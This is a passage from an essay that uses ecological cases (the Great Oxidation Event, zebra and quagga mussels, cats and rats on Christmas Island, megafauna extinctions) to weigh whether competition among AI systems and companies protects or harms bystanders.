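An additional rival helps a third party if it prevents more harm than it causes. This is most likely when it competes fiercely with the other rivals for something the third party doesn't need, as the *E. coli* did. AI systems that competed only for customers could drive each other out of business without taking anything from a third party. If they also competed for land, water and electricity, the winner might leave the third party less of these than the loser did.

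A protector also has to arrive in time. In the Lotka–Volterra example, if *B* harmed *C* by 1.1 instead of 0.8, *C* would slowly die out. If *A* arrived while some of *C* remained, *C* would recover to 0.79, but if *C* had already died out, nothing *A* did to *B* could bring it back. Similarly, a company that invents a cleaner process after its competitors have poisoned a river may help people who move there later, but not those who already drank the water.

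The harm the protector itself does must also stay small. In the example, *A* can never grow beyond a size of 1, so *C* never loses more than 0.1 to it. AI companies have no such fixed limit. If feral systems became better at hiding, the systems that hunted them might need more and more electricity, until they harmed the town more than they protected it.

Ecological models can also help people measure the danger. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three risk indicators from population and ecosystem models and consider how governments could improve AI policy. Crawley and Tanaka's proposed critical population size is another such measure. But a rapidly growing population of AI systems could either threaten people or protect them from something worse, so its size and growth alone do not show whether bystanders gain or lose.

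Ecologists can learn more by removing one species and watching what happens to the rest. De Scally and McDonald mention a community of four species that kept out invaders, where such experiments showed that no single species was indispensable. Researchers could do something similar with AI when a company closes its data centres for maintenance. If the price of electricity falls and stays low, the company was adding to households' costs. If competitors immediately take the spare power, stopping one company does little for households. If attacks by feral systems increase during the closure, the company may have been protecting people as well as using their electricity.

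## Microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen

About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen became a lasting part of the Earth's atmosphere, a change geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight and release oxygen as waste. The event is the clearest natural example of a by-product altering living conditions across the planet, but the role of competition in it is less certain.

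Photosynthesis uses the energy of sunlight to turn carbon dioxide into sugar. The cell needs electrons for this and has to take them from some other substance. Older kinds of photosynthesis use hydrogen, hydrogen sulfide or dissolved iron, as *Nutrient Acquisition and the Metabolic Potential of Photoferrotrophic Chlorobi* explains. Volcanoes and hot springs on the sea floor supply much of these, so the microbes that need them can grow only where enough reaches sunlit water. Cyanobacteria take their electrons from water itself. If CH₂O stands for sugar, the overall reaction is

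CO₂ + H₂O + light → CH₂O + O₂

Cyanobacteria split water for photosynthesis, which releases oxygen as a by-product. A cell in the sea cannot run out of water, so they could grow where iron, hydrogen and sulfide were scarce.

Bacteria that use iron produce a different waste:

HCO₃⁻ + 4Fe²⁺ + 10H₂O + light → CH₂O + 4Fe(OH)₃ + 7H⁺

The iron compound on the right is a form of rust, which sinks to the sea floor. These bacteria still competed with cyanobacteria for light and nutrients, especially phosphorus.

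### When oxygen rose, and how far

The best evidence for the date comes from sulfur in old rocks. Sulfur atoms come in several weights, and most chemical processes sort them by weight. If a mineral contains 1% less sulfur-34 than usual, it contains about 0.5% less sulfur-33, because the weight difference from ordinary sulfur-32 is half as large. In air with almost no oxygen, ultraviolet light can produce ratios that don't fit this pattern. The sulfur then reaches the ground in several chemical forms, each with a different odd ratio, and the rocks preserve these ratios. Once the air contains some oxygen, nearly all the sulfur turns into sulfate and the odd ratios disappear.

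Older clues to the rise in oxygen include beds of rust-red rock, which became common on land only afterward, and the disappearance from river sediments of pyrite grains, which oxygen destroys. Both were hard to interpret. According to *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*, the sulfur record largely ended the dispute over whether oxygen rose in this period. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans* reports that oxygen atoms preserved in ancient sulfate now give a similar date, about 2.4 to 2.1 billion years ago.

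Researchers still disagree about the timing. Science News' *Oxygen flooded Earth's atmosphere earlier than thought* describes dates from volcanic rocks that put the start between 2.460 and 2.426 billion years ago, about 100 million years earlier than previous estimates. A study in Nature, covered by Eos, concluded that oxygen then rose and fell for some 200 million years and became permanent only about 2.22 billion years ago. Other researchers prefer 2.32 billion because they suspect that the odd sulfur in some younger rocks washed in from older ones. *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* describes the question as still vigorously debated.

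Researchers agree even less about the ocean, where most life was, according to *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event*. Some have recently used the metal vanadium to trace oxygen there, as Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *A new study reveals how oxygen first reached Earth's oceans* (2025) explains.

The sulfur signal disappears when oxygen is between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth of today's level. Oxygen later reached between 1% and 10% of today's level, according to Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues (2021), in *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*. The microbes would then have increased oxygen at least a thousandfold, but it would still have made up only about 0.2% to 2% of the air, compared with 21% now. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* gives a wider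 range, with oxygen reaching up to 40% of today's level, still too little for people to breathe, and then collapsing before 2.06 billion years ago.

### How rivals may have delayed the rise

Some rocks contain signs of oxygen-producing photosynthesis from hundreds of millions of years before oxygen built up in the atmosphere. These signs suggest that cyanobacteria did not take over as soon as they evolved, despite their unlimited supply of electrons. Ozaki, Thompson and colleagues (2019) propose in *Anoxygenic photosynthesis and the delayed oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere* that iron-using bacteria held cyanobacteria back by taking up the phosphorus first.

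Phosphorus reaches the sunlit layer of the sea mostly from deep water. Microbes that need little light can live near the bottom of that layer and take the phosphorus before it rises any higher. Ozaki and colleagues tested an iron-using bacterium from Kabuno Bay in East Africa. It kept growing and using iron even after dissolved phosphate fell below four billionths of a mole per litre. They then added this kind of competition to a model of the sunlit layer and a larger model of the world's oceans.

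The result depends mainly on how much iron rises from deep water with the phosphorus. By the reaction above, an iron-using bacterium needs four iron atoms for each carbon atom it turns into sugar. The ocean model assumes that living matter contains 106 carbon atoms for each phosphorus atom, so the bacteria need about 4 × 106 = 424 iron atoms to use up one phosphorus atom. If deep water brings 100 iron atoms for each phosphorus atom, the bacteria run out of iron after taking about 24% of the phosphorus. Cyanobacteria can use the rest, except for what sticks to the rust and sinks. If deep water brings more than 424 iron atoms for each phosphorus atom, the iron-using bacteria can take all the phosphorus.

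Ozaki and colleagues estimate that the ratio was roughly 700 to 2,000 before oxygen rose, so cyanobacteria could have lived in the sea without adding much oxygen to the air. At a ratio of 100, oxygen in the model's atmosphere settles at about 1% of today's level if volcanic gases use none of it up. Below about 20, oxygen rises in a runaway feedback. It reacts with the dissolved iron, which starves the iron-using bacteria and leaves more phosphorus for cyanobacteria, which then produce still more oxygen.

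Competition may have continued to limit oxygen after the Great Oxidation Event. Oxygen stayed low for about another billion years, and *Versatile cyanobacteria control the timing and extent of sulfide production* cites models in which photosynthesizers that used iron or sulfide helped keep it low.

Olejarz and colleagues reach a similar result with a simpler model. The iron-using bacteria keep cyanobacteria out as long as

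*f*₁ − *f*₂ > (*c*² − 1)/*c*

Here *f*₁ is the supply of iron, *f*₂ is the supply of phosphate and *c* is how fast cyanobacteria reproduce, all in units chosen to simplify the equations. In one of their examples, *f*₂ is 80 and *c* is 10, so cyanobacteria break through when the iron supply falls below 89.9. If geological processes remove oxygen slowly enough, the change is sudden and hard to undo. At the removal rate in that example, the iron supply would have to rise above about 98.8 before iron-using bacteria could return, because the new oxygen removes much of the iron they use.

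These models show that rivals could have delayed the rise, but they don't prove that they did. Nobody has good measurements of iron and phosphorus in the ancient deep ocean. The bacterium from Kabuno Bay may also be a poor stand-in for its supposed ancestors, because *Phototrophy and carbon fixation in Chlorobi postdate the rise of oxygen* concludes that its group acquired photosynthesis long after the Great Oxidation Event. However, other iron-using bacteria could have filled the same role earlier, and the same study suggests that this group acquired photosynthesis from an older group.

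There may not have been a long delay before oxygen rose. In *The Great Oxidation Event (GOE)*, Ingersoll (2025) discusses a calculation that cyanobacteria working at modern rates would have taken about 100,000 years to overwhelm the chemicals that absorb oxygen. Some researchers infer that cyanobacteria evolved only shortly before the rise. They suggest that some of the supposed earlier traces of oxygen might have formed when the rocks weathered much later. But modern rates may be a bad guide if the early ocean had little available phosphorus, as the competition models assume.

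### Sinks, ozone and the switch to a new level

Oxygen accumulates in the air only if some of the remains of the cyanobacteria that made it escape decay, for example because mud buries them. Otherwise, the rotting remains can use up as much oxygen as the cyanobacteria made while alive. On the early Earth, even the surplus oxygen reacted with volcanic gases such as hydrogen and methane, and with dissolved iron and minerals. These sinks gradually weakened as hydrogen escaped into space and carbon went into the ground. This second explanation for the delay is compatible with the first, since the rivals would have limited how much oxygen there was to absorb.

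A slow weakening of the sinks could still have raised atmospheric oxygen quickly. Goldblatt, Lenton and Watson (2006), in *Bistability of atmospheric oxygen and the Great Oxidation*, argue that oxygen has two stable levels under the same conditions. At the lower level, ultraviolet light drives reactions in which methane uses up oxygen, keeping it below a hundred-thousandth of today's amount. At about twice that limit, an ozone layer begins to form and blocks some of the ultraviolet light. Methane then removes oxygen more slowly, so oxygen rises and the ozone layer thickens. Oxygen settles again only at a level at least 500 times higher.

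In one simulation, a 3% increase in photosynthesis near the tipping point is enough to trigger the switch to high oxygen. The rise takes 50,000 to 150,000 years in the model, but a return to low oxygen would take 3 to 7 million years.

*Evolution of Earth-like extrasolar planetary atmospheres* (2018), however, found no second stable oxygen level, perhaps because it handled the destruction of methane separately from the biology. *Dynamics of the Great Oxidation Event from a 3D photochemical-climate model* (Jaziri, Charnay and colleagues, 2022) found that temperature affects how fast the air loses oxygen, so changes in climate could have moved the tipping point.

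### Did oxygen cause a mass extinction?

The Great Oxidation Event plausibly caused mass extinctions, but there is very little direct evidence for them. Popular accounts still often call it one of the worst disasters in the history of life. In one account, which Grist republished from Slate, oxygen first poisoned countless species of bacteria, and a global ice age then killed many of the survivors.

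Palaeontologists usually recognise a mass extinction by comparing fossils from before and after it. Shells and bones make this possible for the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, but microbes leave few identifiable remains. The oldest fossils interpreted as cyanobacteria, the microbes that caused the rise in oxygen, are only about 1.9 billion years old, according to *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*. Since even these microbes left no accepted fossils from the time of the rise, nobody can count the species that it wiped out.

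Oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that live without it, so some must have died where it built up. *Inhibition of phototrophic iron oxidation by nitric oxide in ferruginous environments* describes how the habitat of iron-using bacteria would have shrunk. But a smaller habitat does not always mean extinction. The deep ocean stayed rich in dissolved iron long after the Great Oxidation Event, which means it still held little or no oxygen. Microbes that could not tolerate oxygen could live there.

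The microbes also had time to adapt. Even if oxygen rose over just 50,000 years, the fastest rise that Goldblatt and colleagues found, a microbe that divided once a week would have gone through 2.6 million generations. Many may have met oxygen earlier, near patches of cyanobacteria, and evolved some defence against it. Humans would go through only about 2,000 generations in 50,000 years, and they have no equivalent of the deep ocean to retreat to.

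Many organisms still live without oxygen, so its rise did not destroy this whole way of life. Some live in sea-floor mud and some in the stomachs of cattle, where microbes make methane. Iron-using photosynthesizers still live in certain iron-rich lakes, though *Photoferrotrophy* describes their present role in the environment as minor.

The ice age is better documented than the extinctions. Methane warms the planet. In simulations by Goldblatt and colleagues, methane falls to between a half and a sixth of its earlier level as oxygen rises. They estimate this would have cooled the Earth by 4 to 9 °C, possibly enough to start an extreme glaciation. If so, cyanobacteria could have harmed organisms that never came into contact with oxygen.

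However, the ice may also have affected the oxygen. *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth's Great Oxidation Episode* points out that oxygen peaked in the warmer intervals between several glaciations. Jaziri and colleagues also suggest that glaciations could have made oxygen fluctuate. The evidence therefore does not establish a simple sequence in which oxygen caused the ice and the ice caused mass death.

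### Who gained from oxygen, and when

Oxygen also made large, active bodies like ours possible, because they depend on the extra energy that comes from breathing it. Ingersoll estimates that an organism that breathes oxygen can get about 15 times as much energy from the same sugar as one that lives without it.

It is uncertain how soon any organism could use the new gas. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* dates the enzymes for breathing oxygen to after atmospheric oxygen rose. Ingersoll, by contrast, thinks that breathing oxygen began earlier and helped cause the rise. In this proposal, cyanobacteria that breathed oxygen had more energy for photosynthesis and so made more oxygen. The process could have started in small bubbles inside mats of microbes, where oxygen collected while the air outside had almost none. If the enzymes came later, oxygen at first harmed some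 microbes, and its main benefit came only after others evolved to breathe it.

A preprint from April 2026 puts these gains and losses into a wider comparison. Wong Hearing, Williams and colleagues, in *Humans could become the greatest driver of biosphere net gain*, define a biosphere disruptor as anything that forces large evolutionary changes across the globe. They compare 30 past cases and sort them by how long the disruptor lasted:

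| | Transient disruptors | Persistent disruptors |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Asteroid impacts, massive volcanic eruptions | Oxygen, land plants, flowering plants |
| Number of cases | 25 | 5 |
| Average duration | 800,000 years | 160 million years |
| Usual source | Outside the living world | Living things |
| Usual result | Fewer species and less living matter | More species and more living matter in the long run |

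Oxygen belongs in the right-hand column because it stayed and life eventually became more varied and productive. Wong Hearing and colleagues accept that it first caused significant disruption, but they also report that the total growth of living matter rose during the Great Oxidation Event, perhaps above modern levels, then fell back for most of roughly the next 1.5 billion years. If growth fell when oxygen collapsed before 2.06 billion years ago, the greatest loss of living matter may have happened when oxygen decreased, which does not fit a simple account of oxygen poisoning life.

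The five cases compared are too few to establish that lasting changes made by living things turn out well. They are also subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be here to record a change that had killed everything. Wong Hearing and colleagues mention the possibility that most planets where life begins lose it early, because conditions change faster than life can stabilise them. They also think people could become a persistent disruptor that leaves the Earth poorer.

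A long-term gain may not help bystanders. Animals appeared more than 1.5 billion years after the Great Oxidation Event, so their success did nothing for the microbes that oxygen poisoned. Flowering plants are a milder example. Their spread helped many new insects, birds and mammals evolve, while conifers retreated to colder and less productive places. If competing AI systems produced many new forms of intelligence but left fewer people, a measure of total gain might still count the change as an improvement.

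### What competition contributed

Photosynthesizers competed for light and phosphorus, but the harm came from oxygen, a by-product of photosynthesis. A cyanobacterium that made less oxygen would also have made less sugar and grown more slowly than its neighbours, and no outside party could force it to make less. The analogy with AI therefore fits very well in one respect, since no rival gains by holding back.

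The analogy holds less well for the rivals' shared effects. All strains of cyanobacteria released oxygen, so their effects added up however fiercely they competed. But in the best-studied rivalry of the period, cyanobacteria competed with iron-using bacteria, which released rust and kept oxygen down by taking phosphorus.

The iron-using bacteria also lost much of their habitat, but they lost it as competitors rather than bystanders. Microbes that fed on dead matter and made methane are a better example of harm to a bystander. They did not compete with cyanobacteria for light, and much of the dead matter they fed on probably came from cyanobacteria. They still could no longer live near the surface once the water there filled with oxygen. Trading with a powerful group, or living off what it leaves behind, does not protect a bystander from that group's other waste.

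A single species of cyanobacteria with no rivals would also have released oxygen, and the model by Olejarz and colleagues implies that it might have changed the air sooner. With an iron supply of 100 and the other values from the earlier example, oxygen stays near zero when iron-using bacteria dominate but settles at about 8.9 in the model's units when they are absent. Here the rivals protect the microbes that oxygen would harm, much as the *E. coli* protected the yeast in the laboratory.

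Competition among cyanobacteria could have worked in the opposite direction if it favoured faster-growing strains. In the same model, doubling *c* from 10 to 20 lets cyanobacteria break through at an iron supply of 99.95 instead of 89.9. If iron was becoming scarcer over millions of years, the faster strain would have changed the air earlier. But it would hardly have changed how much oxygen cyanobacteria eventually made, because phosphate limits production. The slower strain already uses 79.9 of the 80 units available, and the faster one uses 79.95.

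Olejarz and colleagues cannot rule out that cyanobacteria improved in this way, but there is no good evidence of how much they improved or whether rivalry was the reason. Competition may have delayed the rise of oxygen by hundreds of millions of years, brought it forward, or made little difference. The case is therefore strong evidence that growing organisms can change the world for others through their waste, but weak evidence that competition makes such a change worse.

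The protection one rival provides against another can end when it loses a resource it depends on. Iron-using bacteria could limit cyanobacteria only while the sea supplied enough iron, and every increase in oxygen removed some of that iron. Similarly, a company whose AI systems pollute little might keep a dirtier competitor small by buying up scarce chips. People near the competitor's power plants would benefit until the cleaner company ran short of money or the competitor found a way to cut off its funding.

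## Invasive species that compete with each other

Ecologists have much better evidence about competition between invasive species than between ancient microbes, because they can watch invaders, put them in tanks together and sometimes remove one from an island. A species is invasive if people have brought it to a new region where it has settled, spread and caused ecological or economic damage. Native species are the bystanders in this competition, though some also compete with the invaders for food or space.

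### Whether invaders block or help each other

In 1958, the ecologist Charles Elton argued that a place with many species is hard to invade, because a newcomer is likely to meet a competitor or predator that keeps it out. Ecologists call this biotic resistance. Established invaders add to this resistance by using food and space that later arrivals would need. New invasions should therefore become rarer as a place fills up.

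Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle proposed in 1999 that invaders often make it easier for others to settle, multiply or do damage, so invasions speed up. They called this invasional meltdown. *Revisiting invasional meltdown* (Ricciardi and Simberloff, 2025) calls Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, an excellent example. Yellow crazy ants reached the island in the early 1900s and stayed scarce for decades. Scale insects arrived later, and the ants fed on their sugary honeydew. By the 1990s the ants had formed a vast supercolony, which swarmed over the island's red crabs and sprayed them with acid. The crabs had been eating seedlings, fallen leaves and giant African land snails. As the crabs disappeared, leaves piled up, seedlings grew more densely, and the snails, also invaders, spread through the forest.

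The ants and the scale insects were partners, so their success is a warning about AI systems that cooperate, but it offers little evidence about rivals. Ricciardi and Simberloff also accept that researchers have rarely demonstrated a full meltdown, in which many invaders help each other and new ones accumulate ever faster. In *Two's company?*, Simberloff (2015) complained that many writers used the term merely as a metaphor.

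Among animals, invaders harm each other more often than they help. Jackson (2015), in *Interactions among multiple invasive animals*, collected 179 observations of one invasive animal's effect on another. About 46% were neutral, 39% harmful and 16% helpful. In 57 of them, she could compare how well an invader did alone and with the other species. Invaders did worse together, by an average of 0.69 standard deviations. The average drop was 0.97 in controlled experiments but only 0.27 in the field, and the field result could be due to chance. Animals in a tank cannot get away from each other, so experiments may exaggerate how much invaders compete in the wild.

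Plants show a similar pattern. Harmful and neutral interactions were more common than helpful ones in 201 observations of non-native plants from 65 studies. Helpful interactions were three times as common when the neighbouring plant enriched the soil with nitrogen.

*Structuring evidence for invasional meltdown* (Braga, Gómez-Aparicio and colleagues, 2017) seems to contradict these results. Of the 150 studies it reviewed, 95 supported the meltdown hypothesis, 35 counted against it and 20 were mixed. However, it included only papers that cited Simberloff and Von Holle's article, and researchers who cite that article may be more likely to have found invaders helping each other. The review also counted one-sided help, such as a bird spreading the seeds of an invasive shrub. Of the 34 studies in which two invaders affected each other, 18 supported the hypothesis and 14 counted against it, a difference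 that could easily be due to chance. Only 21 studies measured effects on whole communities of species.

Jeschke et al. (2012) also found more support for invasional meltdown than for biotic resistance, although support for both had declined over time. Both ideas can be right, since an invader may compete with one species and feed another. But neither is enough to tell us how much natives suffer. In Kuebbing's *Invasive non-native plants have a greater effect on neighbouring natives*, non-native plants harmed natives about twice as much as they harmed each other. They also did five times better next to a native than next to another non-native. Invaders can therefore accumulate in a place even though they compete with each other, because natives hinder them less than other invaders do.

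### Whether two invaders do twice the damage

Ecologists measure joint damage by comparing native species in four situations: without invaders, with each of two invaders alone, and with both. If *U* is the number of native animals without invaders, *A* the number with the first invader alone and *B* the number with the second alone, simple addition predicts that the number left with both will be

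*P* = *U* + (*A* − *U*) + (*B* − *U*)

Suppose a pond has 100 native snails without invaders, 70 with signal crayfish and 60 with red swamp crayfish. If the two effects add up, 30 snails will be left when both crayfish are present. The table shows what other results would mean.

| Snails left with both crayfish | Joint damage | Effect of adding signal crayfish to a pond with red swamp crayfish |
|---|---|---|
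| 20 | Larger than the sum | 40 fewer snails |
| 30 | Equal to the sum | 30 fewer snails |
| 50 | Smaller than the sum | 10 fewer snails |
| 60 | Smaller than the sum | No change |
| 80 | Smaller than the sum | 20 more snails |

When two invaders together do less damage than the sum of what each does alone, the second may therefore have made things worse, changed nothing or protected the natives. Only the last outcome would support the hope that rivals keep bystanders safe.

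Jackson found 45 suitable measurements in 15 papers, nearly all from lakes, rivers and the sea. The invaders' joint damage equalled the sum of their separate damage in 58% of the measurements, was smaller in 38% and was larger in 4%. On average, it was smaller than the sum. Ahmad, Lone and colleagues found the same pattern in a more recent review, *A global synthesis of the ecological effects of co-invasions*, which used 256 measurements from 36 studies of plants and animals. Joint damage may equal the sum less often than Jackson's counts suggest, because Jackson recorded the two as equal whenever the data could not rule that out, and small studies can rule out very little.

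The low average is partly a result of the method. If each of two predators alone would kill 60 of 100 snails, adding their effects gives 120 deaths, which is impossible. If each kills 60% of the snails available to it, 84 die. The combined damage is then less than the sum, even though neither predator has hindered the other.

Jackson suggests that the first invader often eliminates the sensitive native species, so a second invader with similar habits finds only the tough ones. A summary of her study from the research centre where she worked concludes that two invaders may affect an ecosystem in the same way as one. She points out that people may then have to control both invaders before the natives recover. If two companies' AI systems could each replace the same 1,000 translators, the second company would add no job losses, but closing only one of them would not bring the jobs back.

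In these reviews, invaders rarely do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, but when they do, the damage can be severe. *Cumulative impacts from co-occurring non-native species* (Velle, Bryn and colleagues, 2026), a report for a Norwegian scientific committee, gives the example of Hawaii, where introduced mosquitoes spread an introduced malaria among native birds. The report also warns that pressures that only add up can cross a threshold. For example, if the fish in a lake die once its oxygen falls by half, two invaders that each remove 30% of the oxygen will kill them, though either alone would not.

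### Zebra and quagga mussels

Zebra mussels and quagga mussels are close relatives from the region around the Black and Caspian Seas. Biologists first found zebra mussels in the North American Great Lakes in 1986 and quagga mussels in Lake Erie in 1989. *Will the Displacement of Zebra Mussels by Quagga Mussels Increase Water Clarity* reports that the two can reach densities of more than 10,000 per square metre. Zebra mussels spread faster, but quagga mussels displace them after arriving and now dominate the Great Lakes.

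The mussels feed by filtering tiny floating organisms out of the water. *Larger lakes are hit harder and longer by Dreissena invasion* (*Dreissena* is the genus that includes both species) describes such efficient filter feeding as new to the recently invaded lakes. As algae and other floating particles become scarcer, the water clears and light reaches deeper. This helps plants and algae on the lake bed, including some considered a nuisance.

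The mussels also take up phosphorus that the lakes' algae need. In *Benthic invaders control the phosphorus cycle in the world's largest freshwater ecosystem*, Li, Ianaiev and colleagues (2021) calculated where phosphorus enters, leaves and collects in the Great Lakes. Quagga mussels store large amounts of it in their bodies and greatly speed up its exchange between the water and the lake bed. Li and colleagues conclude that the growth and decline of the mussel population now regulate how much phosphorus is available, and that inflow from outside matters less than before.

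Governments try to limit algae in the Great Lakes by keeping phosphorus pollution out of the water. But according to NSF, the US agency that helped fund the research, they may have lost control of phosphorus levels to the quagga mussel, which has spread through four of the five lakes. Limits on pollution still reduce how much phosphorus enters a lake, but they do not determine how much the mussels hold or release.

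Other animals have lost food as a result. *A global synthesis of ecosystem services* reports that zebra and quagga mussels in Lake Huron reduced the growth of algae by holding phosphorus, and that this affected fish and the animals that eat algae. Both species contributed to this loss, although one was displacing the other.

Lin and Guo (2016), in *Do invasive quagga mussels alter CO2 dynamics in the Laurentian Great Lakes?*, estimate that the Great Lakes now release at least 7.7 million tonnes of carbon a year as carbon dioxide. Emissions rose most in Lakes Huron and Michigan and did not clearly change in Lake Superior, which matches how heavily quagga mussels had infested each lake. This makes the mussels a likely cause, since they eat algae, which take up carbon dioxide as they grow, but other differences between the lakes could have contributed.

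It is harder to say how much the mussels have harmed native invertebrates. *Multiple invasions decimate the most imperiled freshwater invertebrates* reports that more than 75% of North America's unionids, a family of native freshwater mussels, are extinct or at risk. Habitat destruction is also a major cause, so zebra and quagga mussels account for only part of that figure. The paper also notes that invaders usually do the most damage early on, while their numbers are growing. If that also applies when one invader replaces another, each replacement could begin another period of heavy damage.

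Competition therefore decided which mussel dominated but did not stop the water from changing. It may still have limited the damage, because the lakes would presumably have lost even more algae if both species had become as abundant as each could alone. But the quagga mussel would probably have transformed the lakes even without a rival, and Li and colleagues present their results as evidence of what a single invasive species can do.

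Ecologists can separate the effect of competition from the effect of the mussels themselves by comparing lakes that have only zebra mussels with similar lakes that also have quagga mussels. They need to allow for differences in depth, pollution and the time since the mussels arrived. By 2010, zebra mussels had colonised 729 inland lakes and reservoirs in the United States and Canada, while quagga mussels had colonised only 43 bodies of water in North America, so at least 686 lakes and reservoirs had zebra mussels but no quagga mussels.

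One invader often replaces another, a pattern ecologists call serial replacement. Pacific rats were the only rodents in New Zealand for about 600 years. According to *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand*, they disappeared from most of the North Island in the 1850s and from most of the South Island in the 1890s, as mice and larger rats from European ships spread. Competition or predation by the new rats may explain this, though the cause is uncertain. Birds that lose eggs to rats benefit from such a replacement only if the new rats eat fewer eggs than the old ones did.

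### Cats, rats and seabirds

Christmas Island also has two invaders that support the opposite lesson from the mussels. Feral cats and black rats reached the island more than 100 years ago, and both threaten the red-tailed tropicbird, a seabird that nests on the ground. But the cats also eat the rats, and *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* warns that removing the cats could let the rats multiply and eat more of the birds' young. Ecologists call this mesopredator release. A mesopredator is a medium-sized predator whose numbers are kept down by a larger one.

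In a hypothetical example, 100 pairs of tropicbirds each hatch one chick. Cats eat 25 of the chicks and rats eat 15, which leaves 60. Without the cats, the rats would multiply and eat 60 chicks, leaving only 40. The cats prevent 45 deaths and cause 25, so removing only the cats would harm the birds. If the cats ate 50 chicks instead of 25, only 35 would survive with both predators present, and removing the cats would help.

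The cats protect the birds only as a side effect of killing rats, much as *E. coli* protected yeast in the laboratory, but the cats also eat the birds. The best outcome in the example is still an island with neither predator.

The number of surviving chicks is also an incomplete measure of how the birds are doing, because cats can kill adults. When a cat kills an adult that would have raised five chicks over the next ten years, the population loses those chicks too, whereas a pair that loses an egg can try again. Removing the cats might therefore reduce the number of chicks that survive in a given year but still help the population in the long run. The rats may also allow the island to support more cats, because the cats can eat them during the part of the year when the tropicbirds are at sea.

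Rats have caused this problem after some real removals, but not most. *Cat Gets Its Tern* reports that removing cats from islands has improved the survival of adult and young seabirds and let them return to old colonies, but in some cases rat numbers exploded afterwards and slowed the recovery by eating eggs and chicks. The rat problem therefore doesn't justify leaving cats on islands as a general rule.

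Other invaders have held back rivals. Velle and colleagues report that feral cats became much more numerous in parts of south-eastern Australia after people removed foxes. In the United States, other invasive weeds have often taken over riverbanks where people removed tamarisk, an invasive shrub. These cases don't show that the foxes or tamarisk protected native species. That depends on whether the cats or weeds that gained from the removal did more harm than the foxes or tamarisk had done.

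### How many introduced species do harm

Most species that people move around the world probably never become a serious problem. Velle and colleagues describe the tens rule, a rule of thumb that about 10% of transported species escape or are released into the wild, 10% of those settle permanently, and 10% of those that settle become invasive. By this rule, about one in 1,000 transported species becomes invasive.

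The true share could be much higher. Jeschke et al. place the tens rule among the invasion hypotheses with weaker support. If half the species that reached the wild settled and half of those became invasive, 25 of the original 1,000 would be invasive instead of one.

Even a low rate can lead to great losses when people move many species. Velle and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2023 assessment by the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, call invasive species a major threat to the world's biodiversity. They add that the number of non-native species and the speed of their spread have risen markedly in recent decades and show no sign of levelling off. This counts against strong biotic resistance on a global scale, although growing trade could be introducing species faster than any existing resistance can stop them.

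The harm falls unevenly. *Cat Gets Its Tern* reports that invasive species threaten about 75% of the seabird species at risk of extinction, nearly twice as many as any other known threat. On islands, according to *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, four of the twelve groups of invasive mammals studied (rats, cats, pigs, and a group made up of mongooses and the weasel family) account for most of the variation in local losses of threatened vertebrates. The survival of bystander species therefore depends more on whether one of these groups arrives than on how many invaders do.

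These rates also show a weakness in the invasive species analogy. Causing damage is part of the definition of "invasive", so counting only invasive species would overstate how often newcomers cause damage. A fair estimate for AI systems would start with all introduced species, including the many that died out or settled without causing damage. But that estimate could make AI look too safe, because most introduced species arrive in small numbers with little help, whereas companies spend billions of dollars making their AI systems widespread. The closest comparison may be with species that people deliberately introduced and kept supplying with food and shelter.

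### How the choice of example decides the lesson

A writer who wanted to show that rivalry is useless to bystanders could choose the mussels, and one who wanted to show that it protects them could choose the cats and rats. The ants and scale insects would suit someone who wanted to warn about cooperation. The answers to the four questions about a natural case explain why these examples point in different directions:

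| | Zebra and quagga mussels | Cats and black rats | Crazy ants and scale insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did they compete for? | Probably food and space | Partly for prey, but cats also ate rats | They helped each other |
| What effect did they share? | Less floating food in the water | Fewer young seabirds | The ants killed the crabs, and the scale insects fed the ants |
| Would one alone have done the same? | Probably, in the case of the quagga | Rats alone might have eaten more chicks | Ants alone stayed scarce for decades |
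| Who lost and who gained? | Animals that depend on floating algae lost; plants and algae on the lake bed gained | Tropicbirds lost; probably no native species gained | Red crabs lost; seedlings and giant snails gained |

The mussel and cat cases differ mainly in how the stronger invader affected other species. When quagga mussels displace zebra mussels, the lake's other animals benefit little, because quaggas filter the same water. A cat that eats a rat removes a predator of eggs and chicks, and may eat fewer of them than the rat would have.

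Native species can also gain directly from an invader. Critics of the meltdown hypothesis argue that zebra and quagga mussels help native and non-native species in the Great Lakes about equally often. Ricciardi and Simberloff reply that the natives that gained have not slowed the arrival of further invaders. The critics' point still matters for bystanders, because an account of the mussels that mentioned only the species they harmed would leave out much of the change.

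AI companies that compete for customers are usually more like the mussels than the cats. A company that wins its competitor's customers needs more computers to serve them, and its data centres may use as much water and electricity as the competitor's did. The cats would be a better match for the obedient AI systems that Boudry thinks could hunt feral ones.

Neither example justifies a general rule about removing rivals. A government that shut down one AI company because of its pollution might let a dirtier competitor expand, as removing cats sometimes let rats multiply. It could reduce that risk by setting a pollution limit for both companies before closing either, as conservationists can plan rat control before removing the last cats.

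## Human rivalry and the extinction of other species

Human groups also competed with each other as they spread over the world, and many large animals disappeared after people arrived. The claim that people drove these species extinct needs separate evidence from the claim that competition among people helped cause the extinctions. The second species argument depends only on the first claim, but the analogy with competing species depends on both. Testing whether competition contributed requires comparing places or periods in which people hunted the same kind of animal but competed with each other to different degrees.

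### The loss of the large animals

Giant ground sloths, sabre-toothed cats and many relatives of the elephant were still alive when modern humans began to spread out of Africa. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) counted 177 mammal species weighing at least 10 kg that vanished from the world or from a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. South America lost 62 of these species, North America 43 and Africa 18. The largest animals did worst. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report that only 11 of 57 plant-eating species weighing a tonne or more survived, while very few species of small animals and plants died out.

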